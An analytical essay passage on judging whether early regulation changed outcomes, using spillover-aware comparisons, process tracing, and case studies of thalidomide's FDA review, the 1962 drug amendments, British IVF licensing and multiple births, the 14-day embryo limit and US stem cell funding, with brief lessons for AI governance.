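The example so far assumes that the early country's actions don't affect the country that waited. In practice, officials there may read the early country's test results, or companies there may adopt the safer design. Suppose that without any early attention, harm would have fallen by 5 in both countries, and that early attention cut it by a further 7 in the country that acted. The true effect there is 7, but the estimate depends on what happens in the country that waited.

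| In the country that waited | Its fall in harm | Estimated effect | True reduction, both countries added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence from abroad | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Some copying | 9 | 3 | 11 |
| Full copying | 12 | 0 | 14 |
| Risky activity moves in | 3 | 9 | 5 |

With some copying, as in the earlier example, the estimate is 3, less than half the true effect, and it falls to zero with full copying, when early attention has done the most good. *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) explains that the method averages the benefit to the comparison group into that group's change and then subtracts it. Economists call these effects on others spillovers.

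Spillovers have affected real studies. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect until six months after. Websites substantially reduced their dealings with web technology providers, including websites that the law did not bind. A study that used the unbound sites as its comparison group would have underestimated the change. Randomisation doesn't remove the problem. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) analyses an experiment in which the effects reached siblings of the people treated, and a simple comparison of treated and untreated people showed almost no difference.

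The last row of the table shows the opposite error, which arises if companies move risky work to the country with looser rules. Something similar happened when Philadelphia taxed sweetened drinks. According to *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025), purchases fell in the city but rose in neighbouring areas, probably because people crossed the boundary to shop. Comparing the city with those areas would exaggerate the tax's effect.

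Researchers can choose a comparison group that the policy didn't reach, but *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a trade-off. Excluding too few places leaves some that the policy affected, while excluding too many leaves little to compare. The choice of group can change the result, as it may have in two studies of Empowerment Zones, poor American neighbourhoods where the federal government offered incentives to businesses. One team compared the zones with areas whose applications had failed, most of them far away, and found a significant fall in poverty. The other used areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. Butts suggests that the zones may have helped their neighbours too, which would explain the disagreement.

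When companies sell a technology worldwide, it is hard to find a comparison country that is similar to the one whose regulators paid early attention but unaffected by that attention. A small estimated effect is therefore weak evidence that early attention failed, unless the researcher can show that the comparison country didn't copy the early one.

### Process tracing

Another approach, which political scientists call process tracing, is to look within a single case for evidence that officials' actions changed a decision. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines the method as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses, and describes four kinds of test for evaluating that evidence.

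Suppose a public body tests a product in March and the company changes its design in June. A researcher wants to know whether the test caused the change.

- A **straw-in-the-wind** test only makes the explanation a little more or less likely. For example, company staff met officials often that spring.
- A **hoop** test is one that the explanation must pass to survive. The company must have seen the results before it decided. If the minutes show that it chose the new design in February, the test didn't cause the change.
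- A **smoking-gun** test strongly supports the explanation if it passes but doesn't rule it out if it fails. An example is an internal memo that gives the test results as the reason for the change.
- A **doubly decisive** test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. The minutes might show that the board had approved the old design, reversed its decision on the day the results arrived, and discussed no other reason.

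Evidence of the last kind is rarely available in evaluations, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods. In 2019 Collier added a note recommending later work that treats the tests of evidence as matters of degree and uses Bayesian methods, which update a probability as evidence comes in. Suppose the researcher starts by thinking it equally likely that the test did or didn't cause the change. She expects to find a memo in 40% of cases where it did, and in 2% of cases where it didn't, since a company might write one to please a regulator. If she finds the memo, the probability that the test caused the change rises to about 95%. If she doesn't, it falls only to about 38%. Collier also notes that rival explanations need not exclude each other. The company might have changed the design partly because of the test and partly because the new version was cheaper.

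Researchers can sometimes use process tracing to study things that didn't happen. Collier's example is Tannenwald's 1999 study of why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in the crises that followed the Second World War. Tannenwald argued that horror at their use in 1945 had created a taboo. To support this, she had to document the horror, show how widespread it was and that it amounted to a taboo, and weigh other explanations. She could do so because officials left documents and memoirs. But a company that never proposes a dangerous design because it expects the regulator to refuse may leave no evidence.

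Who wrote a document also matters. A press release thanking officials for their valuable testing is weaker evidence than a private complaint that the testing forced an expensive delay. Even complete records show only that a decision changed, so a researcher still needs to estimate how much harm the old design would have caused.

### Lessons from history

Much of the research on early governance draws lessons for AI from older technologies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends historical comparison as a policy tool, but says it is not suggesting that AI companies will inevitably follow the path of the oil and tobacco industries. How much these comparisons can show depends on how the cases were chosen.

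Vermeer chose his four technologies, which range from nuclear technology to genetic engineering, mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from their governance for AI, and partly because they differ from one another. This is a good way to check popular analogies, but it favours famous cases and could miss a technology that early regulators quietly made safe, since few people would cite it. No two of the four have the same combination of risks, military uses, barriers to entry and controllable assets, so comparing them can't show which characteristic mattered.

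Vermeer also counts the slow spread of nuclear weapons as a success. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and only ten have ever acquired them. The counterfactual here is Kennedy's forecast, which may have been wrong. Vermeer defines a governance failure as a broadly adverse outcome that results from a breach of existing controls. Taken literally, this excludes harm from having no controls and harm from controls that people obeyed. His history of encryption includes harm of the second kind, since American export limits led to standards that allowed weak encryption and left lasting security flaws. He doesn't claim that his histories are exhaustive, and he concludes that none of the four is a perfect model for AI.

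*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz systematically searched academic databases and the web for English-language publications and followed up their references. But she left out works that made no recommendations for AI governance, or that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory. The review might therefore miss an author who studied nuclear history and concluded that it had nothing to teach about AI. This weakens her conclusion that the analogy is useful, but not her account of how people use it.

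The 43 works are also not 43 separate pieces of evidence, because many examine the same events. Three of them consider secrecy in the early atomic age and reach different judgements. One finds that the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success at best, another stresses that Soviet spies defeated the secrecy of the American bomb project, and the third warns that secrecy can damage deliberation and trust. Hatz reports the authors' own caveats that history offers no direct counterfactual, that there is only one case, and that the surviving record may be biased. She finds the analogy useful for supplying concepts, warning of what might fail and widening the range of policies people consider, none of which requires knowing what caused what.

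AI Impacts studies cases in which people held back from a valuable technology. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the group finds cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing. Its list *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes three cases it has investigated: geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), nuclear power and human challenge trials. Eleven other entries, including airships and fracking, are plausible cases that the group had not investigated when the list was last updated in 2023.

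A single good case would refute the claim that nobody ever resists a profitable technology. But because the project looks for technologies that people resisted, it can't show how often resistance works or what makes it succeed. That would also require cases in which people were just as worried but the technology went ahead. Korzekwa says he is less confident than his writing suggests, and his main doubt is whether anyone could have captured the value of these technologies. If no company or government stood to gain much, people weren't resisting much temptation.

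The case studies also make claims about the size of the effect that they can't support alone. Korzekwa says safety oversight made American nuclear plants ten times more expensive to build. He also reports that costs in France stopped falling at about the same time, around 1970, then rose much more gradually. France regulated its reactors too, so comparing the two countries can at most show the effect of regulating one way instead of another.

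### Questions to ask of each case

- Why did this government act when it did, and would harm have changed there anyway?
- What is the comparison, and did it copy the early policy or receive the companies that left?
- What did officials know at the time, and how many similar warnings turned out to be wrong?
- Which document shows someone changing a decision because of what officials did, and did its author have a reason to exaggerate?
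- Which prevented harms or lost benefits would the records miss?
- Would anyone have picked this case if it had turned out differently?

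## Did review before sale change what happened with medicines?

People have taken medicines since antiquity, so no government could have given medicines as a whole early regulatory attention. Governments can still give early attention to each new drug by requiring approval before sale. In the late 1950s the United States required this, and West Germany and Britain did not. The sedative thalidomide reached all three countries.

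### Thalidomide in three countries

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957. West Germans could buy it without a prescription, and many women took it for morning sickness. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, about a later dispute over drugs and birth defects, lists the lack of effective drug laws among the things that made the disaster worse, along with West Germans' heavy use of medicines and a government friendly to the industry.

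British companies had to register new drugs with the Ministry of Health, but the main safety check came after a drug went on sale (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978, *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*). Distillers, a drinks company, began distributing thalidomide in 1958. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* recounts that British sellers presented it as a safer alternative to barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time, especially for pregnant women.

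In the United States, a 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had sixty days to object, and if it did nothing, the company could sell the drug. Reviewers could restart the sixty days by asking for more information, as the FDA historian John Swann explains in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024).

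The American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. Kelsey recalls that her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review in *Autobiographical Reflections*, which the FDA's history office compiled largely from interviews.

All three people who reviewed the application found problems. The chemist, who could read German, noticed mistakes in the company's translations. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, which might explain why large doses did them no harm. Kelsey thought many of the reports from about thirty doctors were testimonials, not scientific studies. The FDA told Merrell what was missing, Merrell sent more, and the reviewers still found gaps.

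Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the British Medical Journal about patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time and developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety. In May she told the company that it had apparently known of the problem without openly disclosing it.

The neuritis also led the FDA to ask about pregnancy. Doctors had recently learned that several other drugs could harm fetuses or newborns, and a fetus might be exposed to a sedative for months. Merrell had studied thalidomide only in late pregnancy. It was unwilling to do another study but agreed to put a warning on the label.

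Merrell kept pressing for approval, because Christmas was its best season for sedatives. In November 1961 the German doctor Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to phocomelia, in which babies are born without arms and with their hands attached to their shoulders, as *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)* describes. On 30 November Merrell told the FDA that Grünenthal was withdrawing the drug. Merrell formally withdrew its American application on 8 March 1962.

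By then companies had sold thalidomide in 46 countries, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. About 5,000 of the children it harmed were in West Germany. The FDA traced about seventeen affected births in the United States, and in roughly half of them the mother had obtained the drug abroad.

The others came from samples that Merrell had given to American doctors for trials. The FDA believed that thirty or forty doctors had the drug, but in April 1962 it learned that more than 1,000 did. Merrell had told many of them that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. Kelsey does not claim that seventeen is the full count, because doctors handed out samples casually and nobody knows how many miscarriages the drug caused.

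The gap between 5,000 and seventeen does not directly measure what the American review achieved. If the FDA had approved the drug in November 1960, Merrell would have had about one year of sales before the German withdrawal, compared with four in West Germany. The United States had about three times as many people, so if harm rose in proportion to population and time on sale, the drug would have affected about 3,750 American children. This rough figure may be too high because West Germans took so many medicines.

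### The law, the official or luck?

Kelsey could not have held up the drug without the law. However good her judgement, she could not have done so in West Germany or Britain, where companies didn't need permission to sell it. The law also put the burden of proof on the company. As Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* points out, she had no data proving that the drug was dangerous, and Merrell had given her no convincing data that it was safe. In the United States she could therefore call the application incomplete, while in Britain the same lack of evidence did not prevent the drug's sale.

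The chemist's objections alone would have been enough for the first refusal. Kelsey's persistence mattered more in 1961, after Merrell had resubmitted. The FDA had only twelve or thirteen medical officers reviewing new drugs, some of them part-time, and Kelsey had heard that one drug had reached the market because somebody missed the sixty-day deadline. A busier or less careful reviewer might have let thalidomide through. Kelsey plays down her own part and calls the review a team effort, which makes her account more convincing than if she had claimed the credit.

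Luck also helped Kelsey. Thalidomide was only her second application, so she had no backlog, according to Smithsonian Magazine. She suspected that Merrell submitted a poor application because the drug's success in Europe made approval look like a formality. The letter about neuritis appeared while she still had grounds to delay approval.

An article published by the Cato Institute (2024), a think tank that favours less regulation, makes the strongest case that luck kept thalidomide off the American market. The FDA had not rejected the drug when news of the deformities came from Germany, and according to the article there is no reason to think it wouldn't eventually have approved it. The article quotes two drug researchers who believe that even the stricter American law of 1962 would not have kept thalidomide out. Kelsey's account partly supports this. She had not predicted the deformities,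 and the news surprised her.

By September 1961 Merrell was ready to accept a label saying that nobody knew whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. That would have been better than advertising the drug to pregnant women, but it would probably have prevented only some of the harm. Thalidomide stops the arms and legs from forming if a woman takes it between about the 35th and 49th days of pregnancy, when some women don't yet know they are pregnant.

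The delay also worked because other countries were already selling thalidomide. Lenz could link the drug to the deformities only because pregnant women in Europe were taking it. If every country had held it back for the same fifteen months, the discovery would probably have come about fifteen months later, after children had been harmed in whichever country sold it first. Part of the American benefit therefore came from evidence of harm to children in other countries.

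The difference between the countries could have exposed the drug sooner. Another researcher, H. Weicker, wrote to American medical centres to ask whether they had seen the deformities appearing in Germany. Only one had, in Merrell's home city of Cincinnati. Thalidomide had barely reached Americans, but Weicker believed they could already buy it, and a letter from Grünenthal, its seller, gave the same false impression. He therefore ruled the drug out as the cause.

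### What gave the review its force

The most important feature of the review was the legal power to delay. Kelsey did not have to prove harm, and Merrell could not sell the drug while it argued with her. An official who tests a product by voluntary agreement, as with AI models, can raise the same doubts but can't make the company wait. The sixty-day limit weakened this power, because an official who did nothing in that time had in effect approved the drug.

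The FDA's access to data was more limited. It could demand evidence, but it mostly saw what Merrell chose to send. Grünenthal already knew about the neuritis when Merrell applied, and the neuritis was the main reason Germany had made thalidomide a prescription drug, but the FDA learned of it months later from a journal. When the FDA asked Merrell to question its trial doctors, the wording of the request let the company leave out about a thousand who had not used the drug for long. Those doctors had the drug that caused the American cases, so the review failed here because officials did not know what was happening.

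The third feature was independence from the seller. Merrell's representative called often, and in September 1961 the company brought in doctors who supported the drug to argue with the FDA. Kelsey recalls that the criticism stopped when someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy and nobody had the data. She had heard that FDA staff used to go to expensive lunches with company representatives, but that had ended before she arrived. Some reviewers still left for jobs in the industry.

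### New drugs after 1962

Congress tightened the law in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, mainly about expensive drugs that did little good. Peltzman (*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, 1973) doubts that Congress would have acted without thalidomide, and Kelsey recalls that years of opposition disappeared.

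The amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and ended automatic approval. Companies also had to give the FDA their safety data and trial plans before testing a drug on people, and doctors had to obtain patients' consent. The trial rules and the end of automatic approval addressed weaknesses that the thalidomide case had exposed, but the effectiveness requirement did not, because thalidomide worked well as a sedative.

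Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure how much the 1962 amendments reduced the number of new drugs. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he built a model that related the number of new drugs to prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already invented. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 without the amendments, and he attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 to them.

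The fall would have been worthwhile if most of the lost drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that patients and doctors would stop buying useless drugs after trying them, so demand should have fallen. But the drugs introduced before 1962 kept roughly the same share of sales over their first four years. He also used the American Medical Association's published evaluations, and counted as doubtful any drug that might not work or that had a cheaper alternative. The table applies the shares from these evaluations to the yearly averages.

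| New drugs a year | 1951–62 | 1963–70 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41.5 | 16.1 | −61% |
| Effective | 33.2 | 14.6 | −56% |
| Doubtful | 8.3 | 1.5 | −81% |

The number of doubtful drugs fell by a larger percentage, but on these figures the country lost nearly three effective drugs for each doubtful one it avoided. Peltzman estimated the lost benefit at $300 million to $400 million a year and the money saved on doubtful drugs at well under half of that. After also accounting for weaker price competition, he estimated that the net cost was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on prescription drugs each year.

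Peltzman warned against reading these amounts too literally. The method also assumes that people can tell from experience whether a drug works, which is easier with a sleeping pill than with a drug meant to prevent a heart attack in ten years. The paper leaves aside safety and unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, though Peltzman says that a separate analysis of those drugs makes the net cost larger. But disasters like thalidomide are rare, and eight years of data may not include one that a stricter law would have prevented.

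Delay also does more harm when a medicine is urgently needed. *Peltzman Revisited* concludes that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. A delay of a few months matters much less for a new sedative when several already exist.

### Was it a worldwide decline?

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected that Peltzman had treated everything his model couldn't explain as an effect of regulation. They listed four other possible explanations for the decline in new drugs.

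- It might be confined to unimportant drugs.
- Researchers might have already made the easier discoveries.
- Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that new drugs would have declined even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".
- Better science might have led companies to do more safety tests without any rule.

They found little evidence for the first explanation, since new drugs' share of sales had also fallen, from 20% for those introduced in 1957–61 to 5.5% for those introduced in 1967–71. The other three are harder to separate from the law because they all changed at about the same time. An earlier study by Martin Baily tried to separate them using only American data. Baily included a measure of how far researchers had used up their opportunities, and the results implied that the amendments made a new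 drug 3.8 times as expensive to develop. When Grabowski and his colleagues added five more years of data, that measure no longer had a detectable effect. The same calculation then gives an increase of more than nine times, so the estimate is too unstable to be a good guide to the size of the effect.

They therefore used Britain as a comparison. British companies also did a lot of research, and any worldwide causes should have affected them too. Britain started reviewing the safety of drugs before sale in 1963 but didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1971. They compared the two countries up to 1971, much as a difference-in-differences study would.

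The main danger in comparing the two countries was that the American law also affected Britain. American companies sold many drugs there, so a law that discouraged them at home also reduced the number of new drugs in Britain. To limit this spillover, Grabowski and his colleagues counted only drugs that each country's own industry had discovered, and divided that number by the industry's research spending. Some spillover remained because British companies still designed drugs with the American market in mind. The researchers also treated the entire British decline before 1971 as unrelated to regulation, although Britain had tightened its own rules. Both choices make the estimated effect of the American law too small, and they made both deliberately so that any effect they found would be more convincing.

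New drugs also became rarer in Britain while research spending rose, so the American law probably did not cause all of the American decline. But the decline in Britain was smaller. Peltzman reports that the United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for each British one in 1960–61 and only 0.52 in 1966–71. If the ratio would otherwise have stayed the same, the change in law reduced the number of new drugs American companies introduced by 54%. Peltzman's own model gives a reduction of 66% for about the same years.

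The 54% could be too low because of the spillovers, but it could also overstate how many drugs were lost for good. Grabowski and Vernon found that after 1962 American companies increasingly launched their drugs in Britain before the United States, or instead of it. Some of those drugs reached American patients later, and a delay harms patients less than if nobody develops the drug. Still, given the comparison, it seems unlikely that a worldwide decline explains most of the fall.

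### The first product of a new kind

These studies measure how much review reduces innovation overall, but review also affects who does the innovating. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, examined this for medical devices, using FDA approvals from 1977 to 2007. The first device in a new category spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the second, which implies about 28 months for the first and 21 for the second. Earlier studies of drugs had found the opposite, that the first drug in a category gets through review faster.

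Stern estimates in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* that the delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Study* puts the added cost at $6.7 million, compared with an average total of $94 million. The newness of the technology made little difference to the waiting time. The long delays came when the FDA had to create a new product category, which suggests that reviewers were slow because they had no established way to judge the device. If so, the first company pays for the delay while the FDA learns how to judge the device, and its competitors benefit from what the FDA has learned.

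Small companies seem to avoid going first. Private companies with revenues under $500 million made only 7% of the first devices in a category, but 14% of the devices that followed. The delay may deter companies with little money, but the first company also has to persuade doctors to try an unfamiliar device and may need larger trials, which could also explain the difference.

The Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators* summarises research by Parker Rogers (2023) on device types for which the FDA made approval easier. It reports more innovation, lower prices and better safety afterwards, with gains for small firms. However, officials choose which types get easier approval, presumably those with a good record, so the result may not hold for a device that nobody has used before.

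Other evidence favours substantial testing. Grennan and Town, in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared medical devices in the United States with those in the European Union, which requires less testing before sale. In their model, buyers without any test results would consider new devices so risky that the market would shut down. They estimated that American requirements were close to the best level, and that requiring more testing could raise the total benefit to the EU by 20%. Testing can therefore help a new product to sell, which Peltzman's count of new drugs could not show.

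## Did early supervision change fertility treatment and embryo research?

Fertility treatment allows a closer comparison than thalidomide does, because Britain and the United States adopted the same technique around the same time but supervised it differently. In this technique, called in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and place one or more of the resulting embryos in the womb. The first IVF baby was born in England in 1978, and the first in the United States was born in 1981.

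The British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock what the law should allow. The committee reported in 1984 and proposed a licensing body, and in 1990 Parliament created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). According to the HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), about 19,000 patients had IVF in the early 1990s, compared with 53,000 in 2024. The authority therefore started work while IVF was still fairly small in scale. The United States never created a licensing authority. Congress passed a reporting law in 1992 and otherwise relied on conditions attached to federal research money, on the states and on doctors' own guidelines.

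### What each country set up

British clinics need an HFEA licence to offer IVF, and laboratories need one to do research on human embryos. The HFEA inspects both and can take enforcement action. The 1990 Act also requires clinics to send it data on their treatments, which it has kept in a national register since August 1991. It checks the data and publishes national figures, and patients can look up each clinic's multiple birth rate, as HFEA's *Our campaign to reduce multiple births* explains. Licence fees, treatment fees and a small government grant fund the authority. Depending on clinics for money might make it more lenient with them, though a clinic must keep paying to keep its licence.

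The American law, the Fertility Clinic Success Rate and Certification Act, relies on publishing clinics' results. In Central Florida Public Media's *Trump administration cuts team in charge of researching IVF* (2025), the head of the patients' association RESOLVE says that Congress wanted patients to be able to check clinics' claims about their results. A team at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected and published the figures. ScienceAlert notes that no national law limits how many embryos a doctor may transfer, though most clinics seem to follow official guidelines and state rules.

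Patients in both countries could therefore see clinics' results, but only Britain had an authority that could take away a clinic's permission to operate.

### Twins and triplets

For many years twins and triplets were the main medical risk of IVF. The HFEA's *Multiple births in fertility treatment 2019* (2022) reports that twins are four times as likely as single babies to die during pregnancy, seven times as likely to die shortly after birth, and six times as likely to have cerebral palsy. From 2015 to 2019, about 60% of British IVF twin births were premature, compared with 9% of single births.

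Most of these births happen because doctors transfer more than one embryo to raise the chance that a single transfer produces a baby. Suppose that each embryo has a 30% chance of becoming a baby, the British average in 2024, and that each succeeds or fails independently. Transferring two gives a 51% chance of at least one baby, and about 18% of the resulting births are twins. Freezing one embryo and transferring it only if the other fails gives the same 51% chance without the twins, but seven patients in ten then need a second transfer, which takes time and may cost them money. Double transfers also lead to twins more often as laboratories get better. With a 20% chance per embryo, only 11% of births after a double transfer would be twins.

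Licensing alone did little to reduce multiple births. In 1991, 28% of British IVF births were multiple. In 2003 the HFEA stopped clinics from transferring three embryos to patients under 40, apart from exceptional cases, but doctors could still transfer two. In 2007 the rate among patients under 35 was still 27%.

The HFEA changed course after 2005, when it set up a group of fertility doctors, paediatricians, nurses, patients and a health service funder to review the evidence. The group concluded that being a twin or triplet was the biggest risk to the health of IVF children, according to the HFEA's *The Best Possible Start to Life*. The HFEA also looked at what other countries had done, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The UK Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority’s "One at a Time" campaign*, so Britain was not the first to address the problem.

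In 2007 the HFEA began to urge clinics to transfer one embryo to patients with a good chance of success and freeze the rest. Two years later it set a maximum multiple birth rate for clinics. According to HFEA's *Multiple births report 2015*, this maximum started at 24% and fell in steps towards 10%. Each clinic wrote its own plan, including which patients would receive a single embryo, and inspectors checked its progress. The national rate fell below 10% for the first time in 2017. The chance of having a baby kept rising over this period, despite the worry that transferring fewer embryos would reduce it.

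### The American rate catches up

American figures often count babies, while British ones count births, so a twin birth can count twice in American figures. CDC's *Assisted Reproductive Technology Surveillance* reports that in 2018 about 78.6% of American babies from these treatments were born singly. If nearly all the others were twins, about 12% of births were multiple. The table converts the 2016 figure in the same way.

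| Year | Multiple births, UK | Multiple births, US |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 14.4% | 22% |
| 2016 | 11% | about 19% |
| 2018 (US), 2019 (UK) | 6% | about 12% |
| 2024 | 3.2% | 2.6% |

The American figure for 2014 comes from the Center for Genetics and Society's *More babies, fewer multiple births, are resulting from assisted reproduction*, which describes it as a share of babies. It makes more sense as a share of births, because a share of babies would mean that only about 12% of births were multiple in 2014 and that the rate jumped to 19% within two years. The American figure for 2024 is from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) and covers only clinics that belong to its sister society. The British figure for 2024 is provisional, so the small American lead may not be real.

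In 2014 the United States had 76 more multiple births per 1,000 births than Britain. If American twins were premature as often as British ones, that meant about 39 more premature births per 1,000. The United States was two or three years behind Britain in reducing multiple births, and then it caught up. Britain's multiple birth rate fell to 11% in 2016, and the American rate fell to about 12% in 2018. Britain reached 6% in 2019, and Contemporary OB/GYN (2024) puts the American rate at 5% in 2021 and 4% in 2022.

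Better laboratory work explains much of the fall in both countries. SART, the society to which most American clinics belong, says in *IVF Trends* that clinics learned to grow embryos in the laboratory for longer, which made it more common to transfer just one. Embryologists can see which embryos develop well before they choose. The HFEA gives a similar reason for the rise in British birth rates. Clinics everywhere could learn this method, so it explains how American clinics could follow Britain without a regulator ordering them to, but not why Britain moved first.

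Professional guidance also mattered, and it did so before any British target. Between 1998 and 2011, American doctors cut transfers of three or more embryos by 70%. CDC's *Declines in Triplet and Higher-order Multiple Births in the United States, 1998–2023* found that the rate of triplet and larger births fell by 62% between 1998 and 2023. That figure includes births without fertility treatment, but the researchers, quoted in Scripps News' *Report shows dramatic drop in moms delivering triplets*, associate the fall with changed guidance on how many embryos to transfer. The American system therefore dealt with triplets fairly early but with twins late.

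American practice also varied widely from place to place. In 2018 doctors used a single embryo in 89.5% of transfers to women under 35 in Delaware, but in only 28.2% in Puerto Rico. The decline in triplets was uneven too, with the rate falling by 73% among white mothers and rising by 25% among black mothers. Britain had a smaller racial gap from 2015 to 2019, when 12% of IVF births to black patients were multiple births, compared with 9% for white patients. The HFEA could at least ask each British clinic to review its plan.

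The British target probably brought the change forward by a few years, but it didn't set Britain on a permanently different path. The estimate could be too low if American doctors paid attention to British results, since such spillovers hide part of a policy's effect. It could be too high if British doctors were already more willing to transfer one embryo, perhaps because the public health service paid for many of their patients.

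### Who pays for the second transfer

Patients who pay for their own treatment have an obvious reason to want two embryos at once, because they may need more transfers if they receive one at a time. In Britain, private clinics and those treating patients for the National Health Service (NHS) had the same regulator and the same target. Yet among patients aged 18 to 34 having their first IVF cycle between 2015 and 2019, 5% of births were multiple when the NHS paid and 9% when patients paid. Private patients were no more likely to have a baby. The two groups may have differed in other ways, because the NHS has its own criteria for whom it treats.

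Belgium dealt with both problems together by linking public funding for IVF, from 2003, to limits on the number of embryos that doctors transferred. Quebec later combined funding and limits too. The HFEA cites research which found that in both places multiple births fell and the chance of having a baby did not. Because funding and limits arrived together, the results don't show which of them caused the fall in multiple births. They do show that a government can change medical practice through its budget, without first building a licensing system like Britain's. In Progress Educational Trust's *HFEA publishes multiple birth report*, a spokeswoman for Infertility Network UK, a British patients' group, supports single-embryo transfers but says that patients will struggle without full funding.

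NHS funding became less important as single-embryo transfers became normal. The NHS paid for 35% of British IVF cycles in 2019 and 28% in 2024, yet multiple births kept falling. In 2024 British clinics used one embryo in 84% of transfers, the highest share in HFEA figures since records began in 1991.

### The 14-day limit

Embryo research raised the moral question of how long scientists may keep a human embryo alive, which health statistics could not settle. The Warnock committee proposed a limit of 14 days after fertilisation. Around then, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. The 1990 Act made this limit law and required a licence for research within it, so opponents had a firm limit and licensed scientists could legally work within it.

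For decades the 14-day limit also didn't prevent any research that scientists could actually do, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory that long. Australia, Canada and Sweden are among the countries that wrote the same limit into law, and many scientific bodies adopted it in their guidelines.

In 2016 two research teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the 14-day rule, which had begun to restrict research. Supporters of a longer limit want to study the two weeks after day 14, when many pregnancies fail and some birth defects begin. The International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its absolute ban on longer culture in 2021 and now leaves such proposals to special review. In 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a limit of 28 days. Opponents argue that a limit is meaningless if it moves as soon as scientists reach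 it. British scientists would need Parliament to change the 1990 Act before they could go past 14 days, so the early choice still shapes the debate even though the limit is no longer beyond what scientists can do.

The effect of the limit on British science before 2016 was therefore mostly political. In her book *AI Needs You*, the former technology policy adviser Verity Harding credits Britain's careful search for consensus with shaping what followed the first IVF birth. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, is more cautious in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a review of that book and two others. He writes that fertility treatment has an unusually clear purpose, helping people have a child, which makes it easier to debate and set limits on uses beyond it. He also thinks Harding exaggerates when she calls the British law the most innovative scientific regulation of the century, and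 that she gives great weight to the personal qualities of Warnock and the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. These objections weaken the case that any government could copy the result by setting up a committee early.

### American stem cells after 2001

The United States tried to influence embryo research by controlling federal money. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) recounts how government policy kept federal money out of embryo research from 1973. Congress loosened this policy in 1993, but in 1995 the Dickey-Wicker Amendment barred federal funds from research that creates or destroys human embryos, though private research remained legal.

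Despite these limits, James Thomson and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body, in 1998 with money from the biotechnology company Geron. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health invited applications for research on existing cells. The new Bush administration put those applications on hold, and in August 2001 it announced that federal money could pay for work only on cell lines that already existed. Many of the approved lines were unsuitable for treating people because scientists had grown them with mouse cells.

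Scientists cite the papers they build on, so Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated the policy's effect by counting later papers that cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells published before it. They counted citing papers by authors based in the United States separately from those by authors elsewhere. Because an American decline could simply mean that science was growing faster in other countries, they did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. That field also took off in 1998, spread abroad at a similar rate before 2001 and faced no new funding rule. They measured the policy's effect as how much further the American share of citing papers fell in stem cells than in RNA interference.

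In 2001 American output was 51% lower than expected from this comparison. The gap was 59% in 2002–03 and 29% in 2004–07. By 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable.

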